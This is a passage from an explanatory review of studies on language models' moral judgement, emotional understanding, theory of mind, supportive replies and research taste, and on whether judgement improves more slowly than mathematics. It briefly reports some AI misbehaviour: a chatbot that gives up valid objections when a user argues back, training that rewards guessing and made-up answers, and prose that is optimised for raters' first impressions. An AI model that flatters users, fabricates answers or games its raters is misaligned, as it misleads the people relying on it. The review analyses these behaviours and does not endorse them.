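| Cheung and colleagues | Yes, on the same dilemmas |
| Saim and Jiang | Four people, 100 situations |
| Shaw and colleagues | None; they cite earlier experiments |
| Wasson and colleagues | None; they cite an earlier study |
| Kasat and colleagues | None; they use published norms |
| Libert and colleagues | None |

Comparisons with people don't always favour the models. The earlier study that Wasson and colleagues cite found that people's moral choices were transitive, and Cheung and colleagues found stronger biases in models than in people. A fair comparison is hard to run, though. Someone who reads five versions of the same story will notice and repeat their first answer, while a model in a new conversation has no memory of the other versions. Giving each version to different people avoids this, but then researchers can't measure how consistent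 each person is.

Models may also need to be more consistent than people. Different people's quirks partly cancel out, and someone who doubts one friend's advice can ask another. If millions of people consult the same model, a bias towards inaction will push all of them the same way. People who need moral advice are also often upset, and may describe a terrible day before they get to their question. Shaw and colleagues urge particular caution in mental health counselling, where users will express a lot of negative emotion. Their evidence for large effects comes from small models, so developers need to repeat the test on the models people confide in.

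## How well do models reason about emotions and other people's minds?

A chatbot needs more than sound moral judgement to help people who are upset. In one question from a test of emotional intelligence, your colleague is crying because he has just lost his job, you are about to take over his projects, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. To handle this well, you have to recognise that he is sad and desperate, understand why, work out what he believes and wants (he may suspect that you knew before he did), and respond in a way that helps. A model can be good at one of these four skills and bad at another.

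### Multiple-choice tests

That question comes from one of five published tests used in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025). Six models, including ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, each took every test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025.

| What the test asks | Models | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
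| What someone feels, or what caused the feeling | 78% | 60% |
| Which two emotions someone feels | 85% | 67% |
| What someone in a distressing situation should do | 78% | 52% |
| How you would think about your own setback at work | 86% | 56% |
| What you would do about another person's distress at work | 75% | 45% |

The models averaged 81% on the tests, compared with 56% for people. The human figures come from the tests' original trials, most of which used students. When Schlegel and colleagues gave the tests, two of them shortened, to 467 British and American adults, the average was 62%, so the true gap may be closer to 20 points than 25.

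The models' lead over people is largest, at 30 points, on the two workplace tests. These tests ask people what they would think or do, so someone who honestly answers that they would brood over a boss's criticism loses marks. The models were told to choose the correct option, so part of their lead may come from comparing skill at picking the right answer with people's accounts of their own behavior.

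Memorisation is a weaker objection. The questions for three of the tests are available online, but those for the test about setbacks at work are under copyright, and the models got their highest score on it. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests. People found these as hard as the originals on average, and judged only 12% of the new scenarios to be close to an old one. But they scored 47% on the new test of mixed emotions, compared with 68% on the original, and on several questions few chose the answer ChatGPT-4 considered correct. Those questions may be hard, or ChatGPT-4's answers may be wrong.

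Wrong answers are a problem in the original tests too, because the answer keys come from psychologists' theories or expert opinion. In the test that includes the crying colleague, a theory of conflict management determines when to accommodate someone and when to compromise. A high score shows that a model knows what psychologists in Western countries consider typical or healthy, but not that this particular colleague would want to talk.

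Models also do well when they have to write their own answers. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions From Visual and Textual Data* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 97 on a scale of emotional awareness, on which French adults average 56 to 59. Test takers describe how characters in short scenes would feel, so fluent writing probably helps.

### Hidden feelings and their causes

Models score much lower on FACET, a harder test that Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented across perception, cognition, and interaction*. It has 480 items in both English and Chinese. The researchers tested nine models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which now have stronger successors.

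On FACET, a model has to recognise an emotion by choosing from 62 labels. In English, the best score was 60% when the speaker expressed the feeling openly and 38% when they hid it. In one dialogue, Mary finds that her husband has been deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend. He says he was only clearing his phone's memory. Mary replies that he and his ex are chatting so happily, and asks, "do you want me to avoid it?" The right answer is dissatisfaction or anger.

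Mary's question isn't natural English, and this may explain some of the low scores. A native speaker might have asked whether she should leave the two of them alone. GPT-5 recognised 58% of the hidden emotions in Chinese but only 32% in English. Lv and colleagues checked the meaning by translating the items back, but that doesn't show whether a sarcastic remark still sounds sarcastic. Their main results also include no human score, and two sensible people could easily choose different labels from the 62 available. For example, most models labelled an employee's reaction to vague criticism "grievance", while the answer key had "aversion/dissatisfaction".

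Some of FACET's questions about what to do also have debatable answers. In one, you are the best man at a wedding and have seen the groom behaving promiscuously, but you don't know what the couple have agreed about their relationship. The bride, who is also your friend, asks whether you have noticed anything unusual. The answer marked correct is to advise her to postpone the wedding if her doubts persist. Many thoughtful people would prefer another of the six options, which is to tell her to raise her concerns with the groom.

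A model that labels an emotion correctly may not know why the person feels it. *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (Sreedar, Pillay and Patade, 2026) gives the example of a person who feels both relieved and guilty after ending a long relationship. To explain both feelings, a model needs some idea of what she wanted and what she thinks she owed her partner. The study used EmoBench, a test that asks what people feel, why they feel it, and how best to respond. After training on invented therapy conversations with written explanations, the small model Mistral 7B improved from 10.5% to 20.5% on the questions about feelings and their causes, and from 40.5% to 60% on those about responses.

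The two kinds of score may not be comparable. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a score of 10.5% suggests that the model had to get both the feeling and its cause right. The experiment shows that practice with explanations helps small models, but it provides little evidence about the leading ones.

### What other people believe

People's feelings often depend on their beliefs. A woman who thinks her friends have forgotten her birthday is sad even if they are hiding in the kitchen with a cake. Psychologists call the ability to track other people's mental states "theory of mind", and they often test it with false-belief tasks. In one, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The test-taker knows what is inside but has to realise that the person who found the bag expects chocolate.

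*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the early dispute over whether models can reason about other people's minds. In a study by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do. The 40 tasks were newly written so that models couldn't have seen them in training. Tomer Ullman made small changes to such tasks that removed the false belief, for instance by making a bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn inside. GPT-3.5 often passed the original task but failed the altered one, as a model would if it had learned how such stories usually end.

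In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that reasoning models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude, were consistently less affected by changes to the wording or the story. They wrote a new task for each of Ullman's alterations, in case newer models had been trained on his paper. They think the models have become more dependable at finding the right answer but have not acquired a new way of reasoning about minds.

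A high score on false-belief questions can still be misleading if the test doesn't also include true beliefs. In older benchmark results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 36% of those in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones. o1-preview seems to have treated plain questions as tricks, much as models did in the riddle experiment.

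Answering questions about a story is also easier for models than influencing what someone believes. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) asked models to produce beliefs in characters by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. For example, to make Olivia believe that a clock is in the drawer when it is in the cupboard, the model can put the clock in the drawer while she watches, send her out, and then move it to the cupboard. Harder tasks involve what one character thinks another believes, or combine up to three goals.

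The researchers made 600 tasks from 120 goals in five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Forty people did 15 tasks each, so every task had one human attempt. Of the six models, only GPT-5 did better than people, succeeding on about 80% of the tasks. On those that required a false belief, the paper's figures imply that people succeeded roughly 55% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as people, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 did worse.

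People's results varied less between settings than any model's. The setting shouldn't matter, because hiding a clock takes the same steps in a hospital as at a wedding. GPT-5 did better than people on average, but irrelevant details affected it more.

The comparison is flawed. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two simple practice tasks, which raised the human score. But people had to learn a click-and-drag interface in a session of about 50 minutes, so some of their failures may have been mistakes with the mouse. The invented world is also much simpler than an office, where colleagues gossip, forget and guess. Its characters notice everything that happens in front of them and do nothing until the player moves them.

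### Comforting someone

*HEART* (2026), by researchers at the company Hippocratic AI and three American universities, compared how well people and models give emotional support. It used 300 conversations in which someone describes a problem, such as exhaustion from parenting or a wish to give up, each cut off where a supporter would speak next. For each conversation, 16 models and three people from a pool of 12, which included some clinicians, wrote a reply of one to three sentences. Other people read the replies two at a time without knowing who had written them.

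They preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons and the human one in 35.8%, and had no preference in the rest. Excluding ties, the models won about 57% of the time. The paper also gives each writer an Elo rating, as in chess, using the same Bradley–Terry model as Kilov and colleagues' study of moral stories. GPT-5 came first with 1,612 points. The "Best Human" entry had 1,510, which means GPT-5 had about a 64% chance of being preferred to it. Half of the models ranked above the human entry.

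This ranking calls for some caution because Hippocratic AI's own model, Polaris 4.0, came second. The paper is also inconsistent about how many raters there were and whether they could declare a tie.

People still had some advantages. Models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, while people used a wider range of approaches, although 12 writers will vary more than one model does. In 20 of the conversations, the person being helped was angry or rejected the help. There, people more often named the tension or set a boundary, while models kept reassuring and offering solutions. The leading models had beaten the average person on ordinary conversations but did about as well as the average person on these. With only 20 conversations, the test could have missed a modest lead for the models.

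General ability seems to help here. Across 15 models, *HEART* scores correlated at 0.70 with Artificial Analysis's index of general performance, much higher than the correlations MoReBench found between moral reasoning and other tests. But general ability leaves a lot unexplained, since o3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the same index score but were 116 Elo points apart on *HEART*.

As in the studies of moral advice, the raters were onlookers, and nobody asked the person with the problem whether the reply helped.

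### First on one test, nearly last on another

Lv and colleagues also used FACET to compare the models' replies to people in distress. The models that were best at recognising and reasoning about emotions often wrote less empathetic replies.

| Model | Keyed questions, English | Rank for replies, English | Keyed questions, Chinese | Rank for replies, Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4% | 7th of 9 | 64.3% | 3rd of 9 |
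| GPT-5 | 53.8% | 8th | 63.0% | 9th |
| Kimi K2 | 46.9% | 1st | 51.8% | 2nd |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.8% | 9th | 47.1% | 6th |

Across all nine models, the two rankings correlate at about −0.3 in both languages. With so few models, this is compatible with no relationship, and it is no evidence that recognising emotions makes a model better at responding to them.

GPT-5 came first on *HEART* and nearly last on FACET. One likely reason is that *HEART* told every model to write one to three sentences and acknowledge the person's feelings. On FACET, GPT-5 tended to acknowledge the feeling briefly and then offer a structured list of solutions. When a woman described cooking an anniversary dinner for a husband who came home late without a gift, GPT-5 soon moved on to communication techniques. Doubao, a Chinese model, pointed out what hurt most, that he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife.

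GPT-5's English replies ranked last for sounding natural but second for helping people manage their emotions. Much of its low overall rank therefore comes from its style, which a simple instruction to be brief and avoid bullet points might improve. However, a distressed user is unlikely to start by giving the chatbot that instruction.

The judge's preferences may also affect the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the FACET replies and was also one of the nine models tested. It ranked seventh in English, so it didn't obviously favour its own replies. The researchers chose it after comparing several models with professional counsellors, partly because it penalised replies that were correct but formulaic. In *HEART*, people agreed with model judges about as often as with each other (78.7% compared with 79.5%), but agreement fell to 61.3% in ambiguous cases. When they disagreed, the model judges were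 more likely to favour warm but generic replies.

Both tests score a single reply, so they can't measure whether a model remembers a fear the user mentioned many messages earlier or notices that its advice isn't working.

### Does understanding emotion require feeling it?

Some critics think that nobody can really understand emotion without feeling it, so they would object to these results even if every score were perfect. Schlegel and colleagues cite Perry's 2023 comment, *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*. They distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what people feel and how they might deal with it, from affective empathy, which is feeling it with them. Their tests measure only cognitive empathy.

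Models often identify emotions as well as people do in tests, which is evidence against the strong claim that a system must have felt an emotion to judge it accurately in others. They can learn how grief usually goes from millions of descriptions by people who have felt it, as a doctor can recognise the pain of a kidney stone without having had one. But people often understand others by imagining themselves in the same position, so a system that has never felt grief might still misjudge a widow.

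Feelings can also make people worse at understanding others. Schlegel and colleagues mention that people sometimes misread a partner's thoughts because the truth would threaten the relationship. They also suggest that models can perform at their best in every interaction, but this is an overstatement, since irrelevant emotional details can shift models' moral judgements. Better training may correct such mistakes, and the evidence doesn't show that models would need feelings to avoid them.

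A weaker version of the accuracy objection is harder to dismiss. Feeling emotions may help most where written descriptions are scarce, as with unusual mixtures of emotions or things people rarely admit. Models do worse when emotions are hidden, but subtle cues or poor translation could explain this. A proper test would compare people who have had an experience with people who have only read about it, and see which group the models resemble.

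The objection is stronger when it is about sincerity. If a model feels nothing, "I'm so sorry" is untrue as a report of its feelings, even when it suits the occasion. *HEART* warns of "affective deception", or simulating care without understanding. Developers can avoid part of this problem by having the model make claims about the user instead, since "that sounds lonely" can be true whatever the model feels.

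Caring about someone involves more than being sincere. A friend who misses a meeting to sit with you gives something up, and may still be worrying about you the next day. Making a model more accurate wouldn't bring it any closer to doing this. Schlegel and colleagues reply that many uses don't need this kind of care, since a chatbot can give good advice and help people feel heard without feeling anything. That is a good reply for someone who wants help wording a difficult message, but it is less convincing for someone who is lonely and wants to matter to somebody. Users can tell whether they are being cared for or only helped to feel heard only if they know they are talking to a machine.

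## Is judgement improving more slowly than mathematics?

Most studies of models' moral and emotional reasoning tested each model once, so they show how good the models were at the time but not how fast models are improving. Models could be much worse at comforting people than at proving theorems and still be improving equally quickly at both.

To compare how fast judgement and mathematics are improving, researchers would have to give a series of models the same two tests, one in each field. They would also need human scores, to show how far the models are from human level, and a scale on which a ten-point gain means the same in both fields. Nobody seems to have published a comparison that meets all these conditions.

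### Everyday tasks and the problem of scale

OpenAI's own figures show how much the choice of scale matters. Playtech's *ChatGPT vrea să îți facă viața mai ușoară* (2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced LifeVal, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as finding a home, planning a budget and filling in forms. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 49.3%, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 80%.

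OpenAI surveyed 3,995 people about what they would like an assistant to do. About 100 users then wrote tasks, described the personal details they would give the model, and wrote rubrics for grading the results. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that these users had to show they knew their subject. Someone who proposed a financial planning task, for example, needed several years' experience working with a financial adviser. Astra scored 93.1% on finding a kindergarten after a move and 90.4% on planning meals for a parent newly diagnosed with diabetes.

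For comparison, scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the research-level mathematics test, rose from 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.6% for Astra (The Next Web, 2026).

| | Everyday tasks, GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra | Mathematics, GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain in percentage points | 30.7 | 14.6 |
| Marks lost | 50.7% to 20% | 17% to 2.4% |
| Reduction in marks lost | 2.5-fold | 7-fold |

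The everyday score rose by twice as many points as the mathematics score, but the marks lost in mathematics fell by a much larger proportion. That fall came within months of GPT-5.6 Sol's release, while the everyday score rose over nine months. Points are a good measure of how many more tasks a model can do, but lost marks are better for someone worried about mistakes. The comparison also depends on the highest achievable score. If flaws in the rubrics put a tenth of the everyday marks out of reach, the avoidable everyday losses fell about fourfold.

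The LifeVal result is evidence that practical judgement has not stalled, but it comes from the company that sells the model, and the reports of it give no human score. The benchmark may also measure research skill more than judgement. Jenny Yang, a researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that a better model can quickly pick out what is relevant from a lot of information. That ability helps more with finding a kindergarten than with deciding whether to move.

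### Moral judgements and model size

The most precise figure for improvement in moral judgement relates it to model size, not time. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, January 2026) compared 75 model configurations with public opinion. It took the public's answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that had collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

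Each model judged 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas that varied nine factors, including the characters' age, number and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much it changed the model's choices. If a model spares the younger group in 70% of cases and the older group in 30%, age has an effect of 0.4. The nine effects together describe the model's preferences, and the distance *D* between the model and the public is

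*D* = √Σ(*m*ⱼ − *h*ⱼ)²

where *m*ⱼ is the effect of factor *j* on the model and *h*ⱼ is its effect on people.

Larger models were closer to the public. If *S* is the number of parameters, the results roughly follow a power law:

*D* ∝ *S*^(−α), with α = 0.10 ± 0.01

A model ten times as large is therefore about 21% closer to the public. Halving the distance requires a model larger by a factor of 2^(1/α), or 1,024. The largest model in the study had about a trillion parameters, so by this formula a model would need about a quadrillion to halve that model's distance. The factor is very sensitive to the exponent. Takemoto gets an exponent of 0.12 after accounting for the model's family, release date and use of reasoning, which lowers the factor to about 320.

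Reasoning before answering also brought models closer to the public, but mainly the small ones. Takemoto's fitted equation implies these effects:

| Parameters | Change in distance with extended reasoning |
| --- | --- |
| 1 billion | −30% |
| 10 billion | −20% |
| 100 billion | −9% |
| 1 trillion | +4% |

For a model with a billion parameters, reasoning helps about as much as making the model 20 times larger. The estimated benefit disappears at around half a trillion parameters. In mathematics, by contrast, reasoning training greatly improved even the largest models.

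Newer models were no closer to the public's judgements than older ones of the same size. If that is right, it is a sign that judgement is lagging, since better training methods have produced much of the progress in mathematics. But 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, and Takemoto warns that two years may be too short to detect gradual improvement. The sizes of the commercial models are also estimates.

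Takemoto calls an exponent of 0.10 slow, but it is hard to compare with progress in mathematics because the exponent describes a distance, while mathematics tests report the share of correct answers. Pretraining loss also falls slowly as computing power increases, yet models' mathematical ability rose quickly.

Agreement with the public is also a poor measure of moral reasoning. If people on average favour saving an executive over a homeless person, a model that ignores social status will agree with the public less than one that shares the prejudice. Most participants lived in Western countries, so a model could come to agree more with this average and less with people elsewhere.

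### Does training on mathematics harm philosophy?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI and philosophy for many years, argues that people are better at short tasks with easily checked answers than at other tasks, and that this imbalance is even greater in AI. He thinks people are bad at philosophy and models are worse. Inspecting Intelligence's *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* summarises his view and adds that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which has greatly improved models' mathematics, may be making them worse at philosophy.

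One reason judgement could improve more slowly is that training can reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model learns always to guess. Developers can discourage this by subtracting a point for each wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%. This penalty doesn't help when the best reply is that the question is confused or that nobody knows the answer.

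There is little evidence that judgement is improving more slowly than mathematics. OpenAI's o3 made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, twice the rate of its predecessor, o1. But those questions have definite answers, and both models are old. Inspecting Intelligence suggests asking models questions with a false premise, such as why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent (he didn't), and checking whether they object less often as this training continues.

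A direct test would compare a model's checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training, on philosophical work. If an earlier checkpoint did better, the later training would be a likely cause of the decline. The essay proposes this test, but its author doesn't know of anyone who has run it. The results would be hard to interpret because developers mix different kinds of training. Even a checkpoint saved before any reinforcement learning may have been trained on reasoning written by models that had already been through it.

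The best available trend points the other way. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined three tests of reasoning about questions that experiments can't easily settle:

- Models rate arguments against a position in philosophy, decision theory (the study of rational choice) or AI risk, and the test compares their ratings with an expert's. This counts for 60% of the index.
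- Separate copies of a model give probabilities or preferences, and the test checks that they are consistent. A model shouldn't think that *A* and *B* are more likely to be true together than *A* is alone. This counts for 20%.
- Models answer 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, many involving predictions of their own behaviour or dealings with copies of themselves. This also counts for 20%.

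Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Reasoning models arrived in the same period, so their training can't have damaged this sort of ability enough to stop overall progress, though it may have slowed that progress.

By August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, had scored 73.6 on a scale where guessing scores 0. Expert ratings contain noise, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge of arguments would score about 85 on the test that uses them. The highest possible score on the whole index is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100).

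Models have not improved equally on the three tests. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly, while the best models were still well below the limit at rating arguments. The researchers loosely expect the argument-rating test to start to saturate in about a year. This gap fits the hypothesis that models improve faster where answers are easier to check, and the comparison uses the same models throughout. But models also have a long way to go on consistency, which a program can check, so the hypothesis doesn't explain the whole pattern. The tests may simply differ in difficulty.

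One expert, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so a rising score could partly mean that models are getting better at applying Cooper's rubric. But when several experts rated the same arguments, they agreed with each other more than models agreed with them, which suggests that the ratings reflect more than one person's taste.

### Two tests of research taste

Scientists use "taste" to mean a sense of which problems are worth working on and which experiments will be informative. Two recent tests of taste in AI research gave almost opposite results.

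*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. On the 92 pairs of proposals in the final test, Claude Fable 5 chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Almost every other model was close to chance, including Opus 5, the best model on the conceptual reasoning index.

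With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the test could easily miss a steady improvement from one model to the next. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues think models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question it was written for, which would reduce their accuracy most when both proposals answer the same question.

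The researchers themselves often disagreed. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before the discussions, 68% for opinions they still held strongly afterwards, and 77% once the team kept only the pairs with a clear difference in score. If two judges each independently pick the truly better proposal with probability *q*, they agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 77% when *q* is about 87%. On that assumption, a perfect judge would match the answer key only about 87% of the time, because the key would be wrong about the rest.

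The other test, *TasteVal*, avoids this problem by scoring results. The model being tested plans experiments for eight machine-learning projects, and a separate programming model, which is the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each project has a numerical goal and a limit of 40 hours on one graphics chip. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

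The rate of progress on this test depends on how one measures it. The computing-time ratio has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of the final result, ignoring how long it took, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. At the current rates, the ratio improves 16-fold in a year and quality improves less than twofold, for the same models on the same projects.

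A small improvement in a model's judgement can save a lot of computing time because progress on a project usually slows down. If an expert gets most of the way in 20 hours and spends the next 20 on small refinements, a model whose ideas are only slightly better can reach the expert's final score in half the time. These savings matter to a company that wants to do research faster, but they exaggerate how much the model's judgement has improved.

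The tasks in *TasteVal* were chosen to be easy to verify and to give quick feedback. A model can try something, see the score and try again, whereas in the test by Baig and colleagues it has to judge a proposal before anyone has done the work. We would expect this contrast in results if judgement improves faster where feedback is quick and easy to get. However, this isn't a controlled comparison, because the tests also differ in their questions and human baselines.

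The newest *TasteVal* score needs particular caution. GPT-6.2 Astra now ranks first, but the newsletter thezvi reports that the writer Gwern sees serious problems with the benchmark and that the score may involve some leakage. It also suggests that the test may measure experiment design more than taste.

An alternative is to judge research by what happened after it was published. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes a benchmark that ranks papers from early 2024 by how quickly they gained citations and tests whether a model can predict the order. This needs no expert raters, but citations also depend on fashion and fame, and a recent model's training data may include discussion of the papers that became influential.

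Training on one such test may not help models much with others. A commenter on LessWrong objected that *TASTE* would give Anthropic a target to train towards. One of the test's creators replied that models would probably be much stronger already if skill carried over easily between hard-to-check research tasks.

### Complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra

Users' reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra seem to fit the idea that judgement is lagging behind mathematics. thezvi describes the model as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. One user said it had finished a mathematics project that they had spent two months on with Claude Opus 5.5. At Every, a company that tries out new models on its own work, nobody on a team of 30 loved it, and the reviewers called it "a real step back for writing".

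This evidence is informal because the users chose their own tasks, knew which model they were using and decided whether to post about it. They also disagreed. One found Astra worse than the leading Claude models in judgement but much stronger at writing clearly, while another praised its "detailed incisive thoughts". On a benchmark called GDPx, Astra scored 37.6% for alignment, four times the previous best, partly because it asked permission before acting and kept personal data private, which are also forms of good judgement.

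If Every's reviewers are right, the model got worse at writing while improving at mathematics. This could be because writing is harder to train, or because OpenAI gave it less attention. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that making the models nicer to work with would be a priority for the next releases, which may show how much of the problem came from lack of attention.

### Who decides what good writing is?

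Read Max's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* reports that non-experts consistently but modestly prefer AI prose to human prose in blind comparisons. By that standard, models already write at human level. But the newsletter questions what this preference shows, and there is good reason to doubt that it shows literary quality.

Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* describes how DeepSeek's R1 and an experimental OpenAI model filled their stories with flashy images, such as a jar of someone's laughter shattering on the floor. The essay suggests that both models probably learned this from people with little training who rated samples as good or bad. A striking phrase can impress such a rater for half a second, even if it means nothing. If the ratings reflect that first impression, more of the same training will raise the ratings without improving the stories.

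Presentation may also affect how judges rate workplace tasks. In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that compares models' work with professionals', Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks but 48% on slide presentations, according to The Decoder (2025). OpenAI didn't explain the difference. Neat formatting may have impressed the judges, or the plain-text tasks may have been harder.

Tests of taste can also have cruder faults. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined a pilot of 250 pairs of designs and found that the experts' favourite came first in 95.6% of them, so a program that always chose the first design would have matched the experts almost every time. When they shuffled the order, all five models they tested got every pair right in the craft categories, such as book and brand design, so those pairs were too easy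 to show any difference between the models.

Some critics expect a permanent limit. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Will Never Have Good Taste* argues that taste consists mostly of rejecting things, and that companies can't afford to sell an assistant that finds most of what its users like intolerable. The writer showed the essay to Claude Fable 5.2, which listed five flaws and then withdrew all of them when he argued back. The essay may describe today's chatbots fairly, but its argument is about what sells, and a publisher might happily pay for a harsh critic. The five objections may also have been good, in which case the model's mistake was to withdraw them.

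### Slower progress, a lower ceiling or poor measurement?

There is reasonable evidence that models are worse at some kinds of judgement than at mathematics. Cooper and colleagues cite an early 2026 report by METR, which found that AI agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts", although they were exceptionally strong where progress was easy to verify. This finding describes a gap at one time, which could still close.

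There is no good evidence that models have a lower ceiling on ability in judgement than in mathematics. The score limits that researchers have estimated, such as 91 on the conceptual reasoning index, come from disagreement among experts, and the best models haven't reached them. A model that reached such a limit could keep improving without its score rising.

It is plausible but unproven that judgement is improving more slowly than mathematics. The strongest signs are that models score near the maximum on the decision theory questions but not on rating arguments, and that newer models in Takemoto's study were no closer to public opinion than older ones of the same size. However, scores for conceptual reasoning and everyday tasks have risen substantially. Measurement is currently the biggest obstacle to an answer, since the results of *TasteVal* can support a doubling time of either 3 or 14.6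 months.

Researchers could study this question using existing models. Some developers publish several versions of the same open model: one only pretrained, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason. Inspecting Intelligence proposes comparing these versions, with trained philosophers marking whether each version's answers identify a trap in the question, weigh the alternatives and keep track of what remains unknown. Giving the same versions a mathematics test would show whether training improves judgement and mathematics equally.
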